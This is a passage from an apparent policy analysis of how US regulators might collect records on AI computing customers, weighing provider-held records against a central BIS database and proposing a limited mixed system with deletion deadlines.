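| Identity papers and ownership files | High for directors and for investigations | Needs audits of providers | Moderate | Weak against false names | Provider, with a short entry sent to the government |
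| Monthly usage totals | Moderate, mostly trade secrets | Easy, since bills provide a check | Very low | Good only if someone adds up the providers | Government, in bands |
| Detailed technical logs | High | Needs specialists | Low | Uncertain | Provider, for a limited time |
| Code, data and models | Very high | Needs a judge | High if the government keeps copies | Good, if officials can read them | Developer |

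The ratings are judgements, because no government has run either model for AI computing long enough to measure its results. The ratings for usage totals are the most reliable, since they are based on bills that providers already produce. The ratings for technical logs are the least reliable, and better software could change them.

Private retention makes most sense if officials mainly want to investigate companies they already suspect. A few large providers can answer quickly, and the government doesn't need to build another database that hackers could attack. Allies may find private retention easier to accept than a US list of their companies' computing. But without a tip, it wouldn't uncover a developer using three shell companies, and it gives little protection where the provider and the AI developer are the same company.

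A central database makes it easier than company-held records do to find patterns nobody has thought to ask about. One for AI computing would also be much smaller than FinCEN's, which received nearly 29 million reports in a year. If there were 10,000 large computing customers, one report a month on each would add up to 120,000 a year, few enough for a small staff to follow up on unusual ones. However, one break-in could expose the whole industry's records, and officials could misuse them to favour one AI company over another.

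A mixed system could keep most of the benefit if the central part stayed small. BIS would receive chip locations and a monthly entry for each customer with more than about 100 H100s, listing an owner, a usage band and an identifying number. Providers would keep the identity documents and logs and answer queries about particular customers. Nobody would send the government any code or models. BIS could store owners' names separately from usage figures, so a thief would have to break into both stores to match them.

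This would still give hackers a second place to attack for some of the records, and the government would be tempted to ask for more detail each year. The law should therefore list the fields that BIS may collect and set a deadline for deleting them, perhaps two years for usage figures. It would also need to cover data centres in the US, which the November rule leaves out. Otherwise, the company in Shenzhen could avoid coverage by moving all three of its shells to Ohio.
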